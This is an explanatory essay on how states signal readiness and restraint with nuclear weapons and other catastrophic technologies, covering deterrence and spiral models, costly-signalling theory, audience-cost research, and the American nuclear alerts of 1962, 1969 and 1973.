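# Signalling readiness and restraint with catastrophic technologies

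## What readiness and restraint mean

A government that holds nuclear weapons, or any other technology that could cause a catastrophe, usually wants its rivals to believe that it can and would use the technology if attacked, and that it will not use it otherwise. Signalling means trying to convince rivals of both. The theory developed around nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and researchers have since applied it to cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI). The main difficulty is that evidence for the first belief often counts against the second.

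Suppose a government fears an attack and puts its nuclear bombers on alert. Crews move into quarters beside the runway, ground staff load the weapons, and some of the aircraft fly to remote airfields so that one strike cannot catch them all on the ground. The government means to warn its rival that it would survive an attack and retaliate. In satellite photographs, the rival sees loaded bombers leaving their usual bases, which is roughly what it would see in the last hours before a surprise attack. If it mistakes preparations for a real attack for a warning, it may lose its own forces on the ground. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will probably alert its own bombers, and the first government will then face the same uncertainty about the rival's intentions.

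The alert is a signal, a statement or action by which an actor tries to change what another believes about its capability or intentions. It signals readiness, the ability and willingness to use a dangerous technology. The government sends it for deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose too much if it does. Photographs can establish the ability. Willingness is harder to show because it depends on resolve, which is how much an actor will risk or lose rather than give way. Restraint means not using, building or exploiting a dangerous technology when one could, and reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. Escalation is any step that intensifies or widens a conflict, whether or not anybody wanted it to, such as the rival's own alert in response.

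The US Air Force's Air University, in *Evolving Contexts of Deterrence, Nuclear Signaling, and Miscalculation*, describes signalling as "the unambiguous projection of both capability and resolve". This description leaves out restraint, and a signal such as a loaded bomber is hard to make unambiguous. The same text warns that the United States, Russia, China and North Korea have different signalling "dialects", so a gesture with a settled meaning in one capital may be read differently in another. Verbal assurances don't resolve the ambiguity, because a state planning an attack would give the same ones. This is why there is interest in costly signals, which a state with the opposite intentions would lose too much by copying.

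### Two pictures of how wars start

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two routes to war in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and restated them in *War and Misperception* (1988). In the deterrence model, war starts when an aggressive state underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight. The opponents may have encouraged the mistake by offering compromises that the aggressor took for weakness. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could bridge their actual differences. Each makes threats to keep itself safe, and those threats confirm the other's fears. Jervis nicknamed the deterrence model after the Second World War and the spiral model after the First, but conceded that neither war fits its model very well.

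The two models call for opposite signals. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* traces each to a false expectation. In the spiral model, a government threatens because it expects compliance, gets anger or fear instead, concludes that its threat was too mild, and threatens again. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession because it expects better behaviour, gets new demands instead, and finally decides to stand firm. By then the rival has learned to dismiss its warnings and may end up in a war that neither side planned. So if the deterrence model holds, the government in the example should load the bombers and leave no doubt that they would fly, whereas under the spiral model it should keep them in their hangars and open talks.

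Many spirals arise from the security dilemma, which Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), defined as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This happens constantly between countries but seldom inside one, where people can protect themselves with measures such as window bars that don't threaten their neighbours. An island that lives by trade needs a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy can also raid other coasts and cut off other countries' trade. The dilemma can therefore arise without malice or error. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates spirals of this sort, in which a state knowingly takes measures that threaten others, from those that grow out of misperception. The distinction matters for signalling because better information can correct a misperception but does little to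 reduce a real threat, such as a navy's ability to raid the coast.

Jervis explained the security dilemma with the Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit eats a little, and one who stays after the others have left gets nothing. With weapons, each state's first choice is for both to hold back, followed by arming alone, both arming, and, last, holding back while the other arms.

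Jervis only ranked those outcomes, so the scores used here, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, are illustrative. A state that puts the chance of the other holding back at *p* expects 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) points from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from arming, so it does better to hold back whenever *p* is above one half. If the worst outcome is the state's destruction, scored at −95 instead of 1, it does better to hold back only when *p* > 97/98, or about 99%. Two states that both prefer peace will then arm unless each is nearly certain that the other will hold back. An advantage to whoever strikes first, which Van Evera lists among the causes of war in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, raises the required probability further.

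Jervis reached the same conclusion in words. He argued that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else, and that a state can wait if no surprise attack could destroy it, while a vulnerable state must act on the first ambiguous sign. A catastrophic technology in a rival's hands pushes a state towards the 99% end, and having forces that would survive an attack pulls it back. Whether readiness works against restraint therefore depends on the kind of readiness.

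If a government knew what its rival wanted, choosing between the two models would be fairly easy. Jervis thought that people who argue over them disagree mostly about the rival's intentions and hardly at all about theory. But intentions are very hard to determine. Governments have sometimes asked their adversaries what they wanted. Reading the other side's secret telegrams would work better, until the other side found out and began writing telegrams to mislead. Even a correct reading can become outdated, because no leader can bind a successor. According to Schaub's *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009), Cold War planners in the United States inferred Soviet intent from what Soviet forces could do in the worst case. A planner who reasons this way learns almost nothing from a gesture of restraint that leaves those forces intact.

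The rival may also fit neither picture. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), Glaser noted that a state can be both greedy and insecure, wanting territory while also fearing attack. Threats that deter such a state from seizing territory will also make it more afraid. Glaser also cautioned against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory as a whole. The model assumes, among other things, that the adversary knows the defender is harmless and treats any concession as weakness. One can reject those assumptions and still think that threats sometimes prevent attacks. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, a state that knows it is an aggressor will see a concession as weakness, but some aggressors sincerely believe they are the injured party, and firmness may be the more dangerous choice with them.

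Jervis judged that states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who mean no harm assume that others know this, so they mistake a frightened reaction for a hostile one. Threatening acts such as a new deployment are dramatic, while cooperative ones can look like inaction, which makes restraint harder to signal. Jervis gave the example of the American official Richard Perle, who argued for building up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because the arms would be needed if the Soviets were aggressive and would only waste money if they were not. That reasoning leaves out the possibility that the build-up itself frightens a peaceful rival into hostility. However, the evidence for a general bias is a collection of examples, and Jervis acknowledged that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how well states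 that get along read each other.

An escalating exchange of threats does not settle the question either, because it may only reflect aims that were incompatible from the start. Jervis advised choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival is wrong. That means combining firmness with reassurance, and he admitted that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to do so.

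### Always and never

The same two demands conflict within a state's own forces. Peter Feaver, another political scientist, described the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), Feaver and Geers add a third demand, unusually tight civilian control, which can make the first two harder to reconcile.

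Officials put numbers on parts of this. In *Nuclear Surety*, the US Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each credible accident. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes the measure US Strategic Command uses for the "always" side, which is the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry out every step needed to commit the weapon. Deliberate misuse by an insider is harder to express as a failure rate. To guard against it, the department relies on devices and on procedures such as the two-person rule, which forbids anyone from working on a weapon alone.

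The best-known device is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes an ideal lock as one that would require the highest political authority to enable the weapon at the moment of decision. Wartime communications are too fragile for that, so real locks delay the people holding the weapon until a code arrives. This prioritises "never" (preventing unauthorised use), at the risk that the code does not get through.

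How much restraint a lock provides also depends on who has the code. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains a memorandum by President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on locks for American weapons in Europe. Wiesner wrote that the locks might stop a deranged individual, satisfy legal requirements of American control, keep troops from firing without orders in the heat of battle, or defeat a thief, and that each aim was technically harder than the one before. He added that commanders could, if circumstances demanded, release the code to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapons as ready as they had been without locks. A rival who learns that the locks exist therefore has some reason for comfort, but cannot see who has the codes.

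Delegated launch authority favours readiness over restraint. If a president lets commanders fire under stated conditions, an enemy cannot disarm the country by killing its leaders or cutting their communications. But those commanders must also hold everything needed to give a launch order that looks genuine, so a lock whose code is kept only in the capital would make the delegation useless. Feaver and Geers observe that some publicity about delegation helps deterrence, but too much helps an enemy defeat the system. A rival who learns that generals can fire on their own learns both that a decapitating strike would fail and that a nervous general could start a war.

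Separate storage, with warheads kept apart from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them, again favours "never", and it is the easiest of the three arrangements to see from outside. Arceneaux, in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023), argues that every nuclear state must eventually give its operators the ability to fire, so the important difference is when. Some states do it in peacetime, which raises the risk of accidents and unauthorised use. Others do it late in a crisis, which Arceneaux considers safest for everyone else, though a first strike might then severely weaken the state's ability to retaliate. Russia and North Korea, on this account, keep control central in peacetime but release it early in a crisis, when they would bring warheads and delivery systems together and remove the locks. A rival may well interpret these hurried preparations as a sign of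 attack.

Because warheads in storage are a visible sign of restraint in calm times, taking them out in tense times is alarming. A permanently assembled force avoids this alarm, but its neighbours live with the risk of an accident every day. Arceneaux's ranking is based on reasoning about how each arrangement works rather than a count of how crises under each have ended, and it could be wrong if states under attack behave differently than that reasoning assumes.

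### Four technologies

For the purposes of signalling, a technology is catastrophic when its use can quickly do very large harm that is hard to reverse. Speed leaves no time to wait and see what a rival intends, and irreversibility means that mistakes cannot be corrected. Nuclear weapons qualify, as would a pathogen that spreads easily and kills many of those it infects. Most cyber operations do not. Feaver and Geers noted in 2017 that their effects are often temporary and that even extreme attacks would probably fall well short of nuclear war. Only the worst cases, such as a long failure of power and water across a country, come close. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses, but it could be catastrophic if it helped its holder do such harm, including with nuclear, biological or cyber weapons, or if its holder lost control of it.

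Rivals can see some of these technologies more easily than others. Missile silos and bomber bases show up in photographs, and a ballistic missile, as Feaver and Geers put it, has a return address. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a deliberate epidemic may at first seem natural. Cyber tools are even harder to observe, since attackers hide behind other people's machines and the spying that precedes an attack looks the same as spying for its own sake. Outsiders can spot an AI data centre, but they cannot tell by looking at it what the models inside can do or what instructions they have.

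Who can make a promise about a technology depends on who owns it. Governments own nuclear weapons, and in the United States the president has sole authority to order their use. Governments, universities and companies all handle dangerous pathogens, and groups ranging from military commands to criminal gangs have cyber capabilities. Private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and the Georgetown University research centre CSET notes that their incentives may differ from those of their home state. A government that pledges restraint in AI may therefore be making a promise about technology it does not own, and a foreign government may interpret a company's product launch as a move by the state.

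An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, an infection takes days or weeks to show itself, and malicious code crosses a network almost instantly, though Feaver and Geers also note that a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years to prepare, in steps that a defender has some chance of noticing. AI systems act at machine speed once in use, but their pace of development may matter more for signalling. A warhead changes little in the year after inspectors count it, whereas a model's abilities, and any assurance its owner gave about them, can be out of date within months.

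## What makes a signal believable

Words alone don't prove resolve any more than they prove peaceful intentions. The government with its bombers on alert could also tell its rival that it will fight if attacked, but a government that would never fight has good reason to say the same. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it or by going back on it.

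The rival wants to know the sender's type, a hidden trait that here means either resolved or bluffing. A costly signal can reveal it. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 for job applicants. A degree can show an employer that somebody is able even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people would find the degree too hard or expensive to be worth getting. Political scientists later applied the idea to states.

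### A resolved state and a bluffer

Suppose a state holds a port that a rival wants. The port is worth 100 points to a resolved state and 40 to a bluffer, and the rival doesn't know which it faces. The state would win a war over the port but lose 100 points by fighting it. A resolved state would break even, so it is just willing to fight, while a bluffer would end up 60 points down and would rather give up the port. The rival wants to avoid a war, so it backs off if it believes the state is resolved and otherwise moves in. Either type of state nets zero points if the rival moves in.

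Now suppose the state can order an alert that lowers its payoff by *c* points whatever happens next. If the alert convinces the rival, the resolved state ends up with 100 − *c* and the bluffer with 40 − *c*. When *c* is 60, the resolved state gains 40 points and the bluffer would lose 20, so only the resolved state orders the alert and the rival is right to believe it. When *c* is 30, both would gain from convincing the rival, so both would order the alert and the rival could not tell them apart. The same is true of cheap talk, where *c* is zero. When *c* is 110, neither would order the alert. The alert therefore separates the resolved state from the bluffer only when *c* is between 40 and 100.

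A large sacrifice therefore doesn't prove resolve by itself. If the bluffer valued the port at 90 points, it would still gain by mounting the 60-point alert. The rival also needs to know roughly how much the state gave up for the alert and how much a bluffer would value the port, and it may know neither. Even when the signal works, it is wasteful, because the resolved state has to give up more than 40 of its 100 points to be believed.

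The political scientist James Fearon called this method sinking costs in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) and compared it with tying hands. A state pays a sunk cost at once, and paying it doesn't change how fighting compares with giving way. A state ties its hands by making it worse for itself to give way if somebody challenges it, and it loses nothing if nobody does. Fearon's main example of tying hands was a leader who makes a public threat and would suffer politically at home for not carrying it out.

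In the port example, suppose the government publicly pledges to defend the port and would lose 70 points by breaking its word. If the rival moves in, a resolved state fights, because breaking even is better than losing 70 points. A bluffer now fights too, because losing 60 points in a war is better than losing 70 by backing down. Whether a bluffer would make the pledge depends on *q*, the chance that the rival will challenge it anyway, perhaps because the rival is also resolved. The bluffer's expected payoff is 40(1 − *q*) − 60*q* = 40 − 100*q* points, so it makes the pledge only if *q* is below 40%. If *q* is higher, only a resolved state makes the pledge, so the rival can tell the two types apart, as it could with a well-chosen sunk cost. If *q* is lower, both types make the pledge, but a rival who knows the penalty can still believe it, because either type would fight. If the rival backs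 off, the resolved state keeps the port and loses no points.

The drawback is that a bluffer who made the pledge and was then challenged would fight a war it would otherwise have avoided. In Fearon's models, too, leaders did better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands created a greater risk of war. They never bluffed in equilibrium with either method, which Fearon treated as a puzzle because some real leaders do bluff.

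If the war would be nuclear and meant losing 10,000 points instead of 100, even the resolved state would give up the port, and a penalty for backing down would have to exceed 9,900 points to make it fight. No electorate can impose a penalty that large, so audience costs might push a government into a limited war but can hardly make it start a nuclear one. The economist Thomas Schelling saw the problem in the 1950s, when the United States was threatening general nuclear war in response to even minor aggression. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that Schelling thought this policy left Washington to choose between suicide and surrender. His remedies went beyond political embarrassment and included letting a crisis create some risk of accidental war, and leaving the decision to a machine.

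### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two methods differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. A state incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterwards, but incurs a tied-hands cost later and only if it breaks its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) identified two other combinations of timing and conditions. The state incurs an installment cost later, whatever it does, and incurs a reducible cost immediately but recovers part of it by keeping its word.

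An American nuclear base in an allied country involves several kinds of costly signal. Construction is a sunk cost, and Quek cites $384 million for adding nuclear storage to existing airbases. Running the base is an installment cost, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. The host and the owner also live with the risk of an accident. A public promise to defend the ally would tie the president's hands. Unlike sunk costs, installment costs are ones the sender may stop paying, so a sceptical rival will discount future payments unless closing the base would cost more than keeping it.

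Quek's example of a reducible cost comes from the Cuban missile crisis. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo, its base on the island. Moving families is disruptive, but it reduces the losses in a war, which partly offsets the disruption if war happens. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received that report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. However, he also learned that US forces had gone to a higher alert and that an American journalist had leaked word of an imminent invasion, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

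Quek argues that reducible costs, such as evacuating families or building bomb shelters, may show resolve with less risk of war than mobilising troops does, because they needn't improve a state's chance of winning. That seems too optimistic for catastrophic weapons, because shelters make a war easier to bear whether the state that built them starts it or is attacked. Carl Spaatz, a chief of staff of the US Air Force, considered Soviet shelter-building potentially one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions.

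### Testing the theory

Quek tested all four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly). The participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows:

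| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat more credible only when the cost was reducible. For the other three kinds, ratings fell slightly, though chance could explain the drops. A high cost clearly helped when it was sunk, tied-hands or reducible, but the gain from a high installment cost over a threat with no cost was too small to distinguish from chance. Quek takes these results as support for Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve.

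Comparisons between rows are less reliable. Threats that carry no cost should get the same rating whichever type of cost is being tested, but their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording must have affected people's answers, perhaps because just mentioning a penalty for broken threats makes a threat sound more serious. The participants also knew the exact cost to X, which a real rival would have to guess.

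Costless threats worked better than the theory predicts. In the sunk-cost version, 54% of participants found a costless threat credible. Quek found similar results in experiments published in 2016, in which people played a signalling game for real rewards. A costless threat deterred 51% of recipients online and 56% in a laboratory. Those games were close to the port example, because Quek set the sunk cost at a level that only resolved players should have been willing to pay. Resolved players did pay it more often, but receivers were just as likely to back down without the costly signal as with it, so the senders had largely wasted their money. A signal can in theory distinguish resolved senders from unresolved ones and still fail if the receiver doesn't work through the sender's reasoning.

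In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and on the public. Both groups judged a threatening state to be more resolved when it sank costs or tied its hands. This answers the complaint that researchers test only students and online volunteers, although a legislator reading a short scenario doesn't face the pressure of a crisis.

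Evidence from actual conflicts gives less support to sunk costs as signals. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compares two ways a nuclear power can show that it will defend an ally: a formal alliance (tying hands) and nuclear weapons on the ally's soil (largely a sunk cost). Their summary of the research, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), counts 23 publicly known foreign deployments between 1945 and 2000. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to be attacked, and the effect was much stronger than that of an ordinary alliance. Hosting the weapons made no detectable difference to the risk of attack.

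One reason, as the port example suggests, may be that a foreign nuclear base costs too little to show commitment. By Quek's figures, it costs less than 1% of what the United States spends on its nuclear arsenal in a year, so a half-committed ally could afford it too. Or nuclear powers may have sent weapons mostly to allies already in danger, in which case a simple comparison would understate the protection the weapons gave. The result is better evidence that alliances deter than that deployments are useless.

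### The dispute over audience costs

The standard way for leaders to tie their own hands is through audience costs, the political damage they suffer at home if they make a threat and then back down. Fearon introduced the term in a 1994 article that hundreds of scholarly articles went on to cite. He argued that audience costs were central to how crises develop and gave democracies an advantage, since voters can remove a leader who bluffs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of the mechanism.

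Part of their explanation is that leaders seldom make the kind of threat the theory requires. They warn of "grave consequences" without naming them, which leaves room to retreat. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that created a commitment the threatener didn't already have. Leaders who have made specific threats can still say that circumstances have changed, as the Reagan administration did when it dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter jets there.

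Snyder and Borghard also doubted that voters care much about consistency. Voters judge the policy itself, and they may resent a humiliation whether or not their leader had threatened anything. In 1898 the British government seemed to commit itself by publishing its hard-line correspondence with France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. But the British public was already furious at the French and demanding action, so it would have punished a retreat anyway. Decisive evidence that voters punish inconsistency would be a public that opposed force, heard its leader threaten it, and then punished the leader for not using it. Snyder and Borghard could not find a clear case. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they considered the clearest example of an ultimatum, a democratic leader backed down and, on their reading, was not punished for the inconsistency.

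Their last objection is that an audience cost can work as a signal only if the other side notices it, and authoritarian governments tend to imagine their opponents as more united and less constrained than they are. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises and finding little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, he picked crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. This excludes cases in which both sides tied their hands and then had to fight, where Fearon's theory predicts the worst results.

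Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs will appear least often in the historical record where they are strongest, because leaders who fear being caught in a bluff will avoid empty threats and a sensible opponent will give way before a crisis begins. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this but point out that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that anyone can then check what happened to them. Leaders' fondness for vague wording could support either side, since it means they rarely tie their hands but may also mean that they take the penalty for backing down seriously. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, complained that Trachtenberg had overlooked nearly two decades of work since Fearon's original article and that many of the historical cases were unpersuasive. He added that the theory doesn't specify which kinds of regime can generate audience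 costs, so a failure to find a democratic advantage wouldn't refute it.

Estimates from a formal model give the defenders some support. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, inferred each country's audience costs from its behaviour in disputes, without assuming that democracies had higher ones. In their model, higher audience costs made a country more willing to start a dispute, because its opponent would expect it to stand firm, but also discouraged others from starting disputes with it. On balance, the model implied that higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful. Audience costs were not observed directly, so the estimates are only as reliable as the model.

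Whether opponents notice is easier to test. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an October 2025 experiment that gave 1,404 Americans a scenario in which a foreign country wants the United States to leave a military base in the country next door. In some versions, the foreign country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In others, the leader made no threat. After an empty threat, participants were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own people would approve. A threat also made participants more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points if the country was a democracy and 23.7 if it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

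So ordinary people in a threatened country can recognise audience costs, at least when they are asked about them directly in a survey. Snyder and Borghard had already objected that earlier surveys drew attention to a broken threat in a way that the news may not. The experiment also can't show that audience costs caused the higher expectation of an attack, because people also learn something about a country's aims from a threat. It gives no reason to think democracies have the advantage Fearon expected.

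Reiter's 2025 book extends the criticism to every form of tying hands. Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs. Reiter argues that they do the reverse, because being dragged into the wrong war is so terrible, especially in the nuclear age, that they would rather lose some credibility than their freedom to stay out. He says every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets members avoid fighting without breaking it. If he is right, the alliances in Fuhrmann and Sechser's data were never binding in the way the theory requires, and they must have deterred attacks for some other reason, such as the shared interests that led to the alliance. He thinks leaders avoid tying their hands because it could bind them too tightly, and he doesn't claim that it would fail to convince others.

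A government that wants to convince others of its peaceful intentions could in principle tie its hands as it would with a threat, by making a public promise that would be politically damaging to break. The evidence that voters would punish a government for breaking such a promise is mixed. Survey experiments by Levy and colleagues in 2015 and by Quek in 2017 found that citizens disapproved of a leader who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict, but a 2023 attempt to replicate the 2015 study failed.

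Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested whether breaking a commitment to peace damages a country's reputation abroad. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a scenario in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. This lowered the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was only 5 points and could have been due to chance, although a finer four-point scale showed a small loss.

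Breaking a promise therefore seems to damage a rival's credibility more than a friend's, which is useful because rivals most need to be believed. But the penalty was narrow. Takei also asked about support for the policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and in its citizens. Only three of those eight comparisons showed a clear loss, and none showed a larger loss for China than for Japan. Willingness to cooperate held up even where belief in future promises had fallen. Takei leaves open whether the prospect of such a loss makes a promise more believable when a government first gives it, as it must for the promise to count as a signal.

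## Showing readiness: alerts, deployments and nuclear threats

In the port example, the alert's only effect was to lose the state some points. A real alert also makes a force quicker to fire or harder to destroy, and a government may order one more for those effects than to send a message. The nuclear policy specialist George Perkovich (2026) gives three reasons for changing the posture of nuclear forces in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*: a government may be preparing to launch, trying to impress an adversary, or protecting its weapons from attack. It may have more than one reason at once.

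### What an alert changes

The US military ranks its readiness on the DEFCON (defence condition) scale, from 5, the lowest alert level, to 1, which means that nuclear war is imminent. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) traces the scale to 1959, when the Pentagon wanted a systematic way to raise alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, went from its usual DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 2, the highest alert American forces have ever reached.

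About one in eight of SAC's B-52 bombers was in the air at any time, and most of the rest could take off within 15 minutes, according to History in Pieces. *SAC during the 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Ritter, 2012) describes crews flying 24-hour missions with nuclear weapons on board. At the peak, SAC launched 75 of these flights a day, with about 133 tankers to refuel them. It also scattered 183 B-47 bombers across military and civilian airfields.

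During the Cuban Missile Crisis, US missile crews tried to get every missile ready, including those set up for training. When they ran out of propellant, they turned to civilian supplies. They also received special orders to bypass certain safety rules. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012), the number of intercontinental missiles ready to fire rose from 132 to 182. Seven submarines carried another 112 warheads.

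Some of these steps were more threatening than others. Bombers in the air and submarines at sea would probably survive a surprise attack, whereas fuelling a missile at a known site lets it launch sooner but makes it no safer on the ground. SAC took all the steps together, so even a well-informed Soviet officer could not have told whether the United States expected to attack or to be attacked.

A rival also sees only part of an alert. It can photograph bombers and detect changes in radio traffic, but it will struggle to tell whether a missile in a silo has fuel or how quickly a crew could reach its aircraft. It may know that a submarine has left port but not where it went. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Emmanuel Macron sent two French missile submarines to join the one already on patrol. France had never before had three of its four missile submarines at sea at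 once. Macron did not announce the move, but Perkovich reports that he meant Russia to notice it.

### Three American alerts

Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) show that the United States used alerts almost routinely in the 1950s and early 1960s. The alerts worried allies as well as enemies. In 1959, Canadian officials feared that the Strategic Air Command's nuclear-armed flights over their country might set off a war.

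In 1962 the United States wanted to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba while deterring a military response to its blockade. On 22 October President Kennedy announced the blockade and warned that the United States would answer any missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. *Gambling with Armageddon* (Sherwin, 2020) dates the Strategic Air Command's (SAC) move to DEFCON 2 to 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the blockade began. *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr) counts 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready for use by that day. According to *We Stood Eyeball to Eyeball* (2015), from the history blog JFK+50, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, broadcast an alert message on open radio channels, so anyone listening could understand it.

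*A Reconsideration of the Role of SIGINT during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a US National Security Agency history that draws on Soviet archives, describes how Soviet intelligence tracked American alerts. Before Kennedy's speech, Soviet monitors had noticed more SAC aircraft on alert and orders for senior officers to be on call at the Pentagon. Soviet leaders largely ignored these signs because they found an American attack on Cuba almost impossible to believe. On 24 October the monitors in Washington worked out that some forces, probably SAC's, had gone to DEFCON 2, but the news probably did not reach Moscow until 26 October, at about the same time as the report on American hospitals. Soviet leaders were now so sure of an air strike that they let their commander in Cuba fire on American aircraft if he believed an attack was under way.

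Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Norris thinks that fear of losing control of events was a key reason for the settlement, especially on the Soviet side. The alert probably added to that fear. But Khrushchev was also facing an invasion and won concessions, so the outcome doesn't show how much the alert achieved. SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November, more than three weeks after the deal.

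Seven years later, President Nixon ordered an alert that he wanted Soviet leaders to notice and the public to miss. Burr and Kimball (2015) date it to 13–30 October 1969. Nixon hoped that Moscow would press its ally North Vietnam to make concessions in peace talks if Soviet leaders thought he might do something extreme, an idea later known as the madman theory. He had already ordered the navy to practise laying mines so that North Vietnam would expect it to close the port of Haiphong. He had also threatened "measures of great consequence and force" unless Hanoi made concessions by 1 November. He then shelved the planned attack on North Vietnam, partly because he feared upheaval at home, and ordered the alert instead.

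The Pentagon had to find measures that Soviet intelligence would detect but not find alarming. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reconstructs its choices from declassified papers. It stopped training flights, imposed radio silence, loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers and kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could. Towards the end of the alert, armed B-52s flew over Alaska. Planners rejected extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border because these might cause an incident. The commanders who carried out the orders did not know what they were for.

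There is little evidence of how Moscow interpreted the alert. A Pentagon memorandum of 22 October reported that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended continuing that exercise. The Soviet Union did not help with Vietnam. Burr and Kimball suggest that the alert may have looked pointless or unconvincing because the two countries were not in a crisis. American historians still disagree about its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that the editors of the State Department's official documents offered two explanations: pressure over Vietnam, or a warning to the Soviet Union not to attack China. The diary of Nixon's chief of staff supports the first, since it records Kissinger describing "signal-type activity" meant to jar the Soviets and North Vietnamese. Soviet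 officers had little chance of inferring the purpose from ship movements if it is hard to establish even with the files open.

In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) judged Nixon's nuclear alert ineffective and dangerous. They found that commanders resisted or ignored some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously because those orders suited their own organisations. They conclude that many details of the alert reflected the military's interests as much as Nixon's strategy. A rival that studies such details to infer a president's intentions may therefore be misled by choices that commanders made for their own reasons.

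The alert of October 1973 had a clearer purpose. Egypt and Israel were at war, and a ceasefire had broken down. Kissinger had secretly told Israel it could breach the ceasefire, according to the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003). On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that Moscow might send troops on its own. Kissinger and other senior officials responded by putting American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3. In a 1985 interview that Perkovich quotes, Kissinger said that they wanted Soviet intelligence to detect that personnel were being recalled from leave and more bombers put on alert, and that they were far from deciding on nuclear war.

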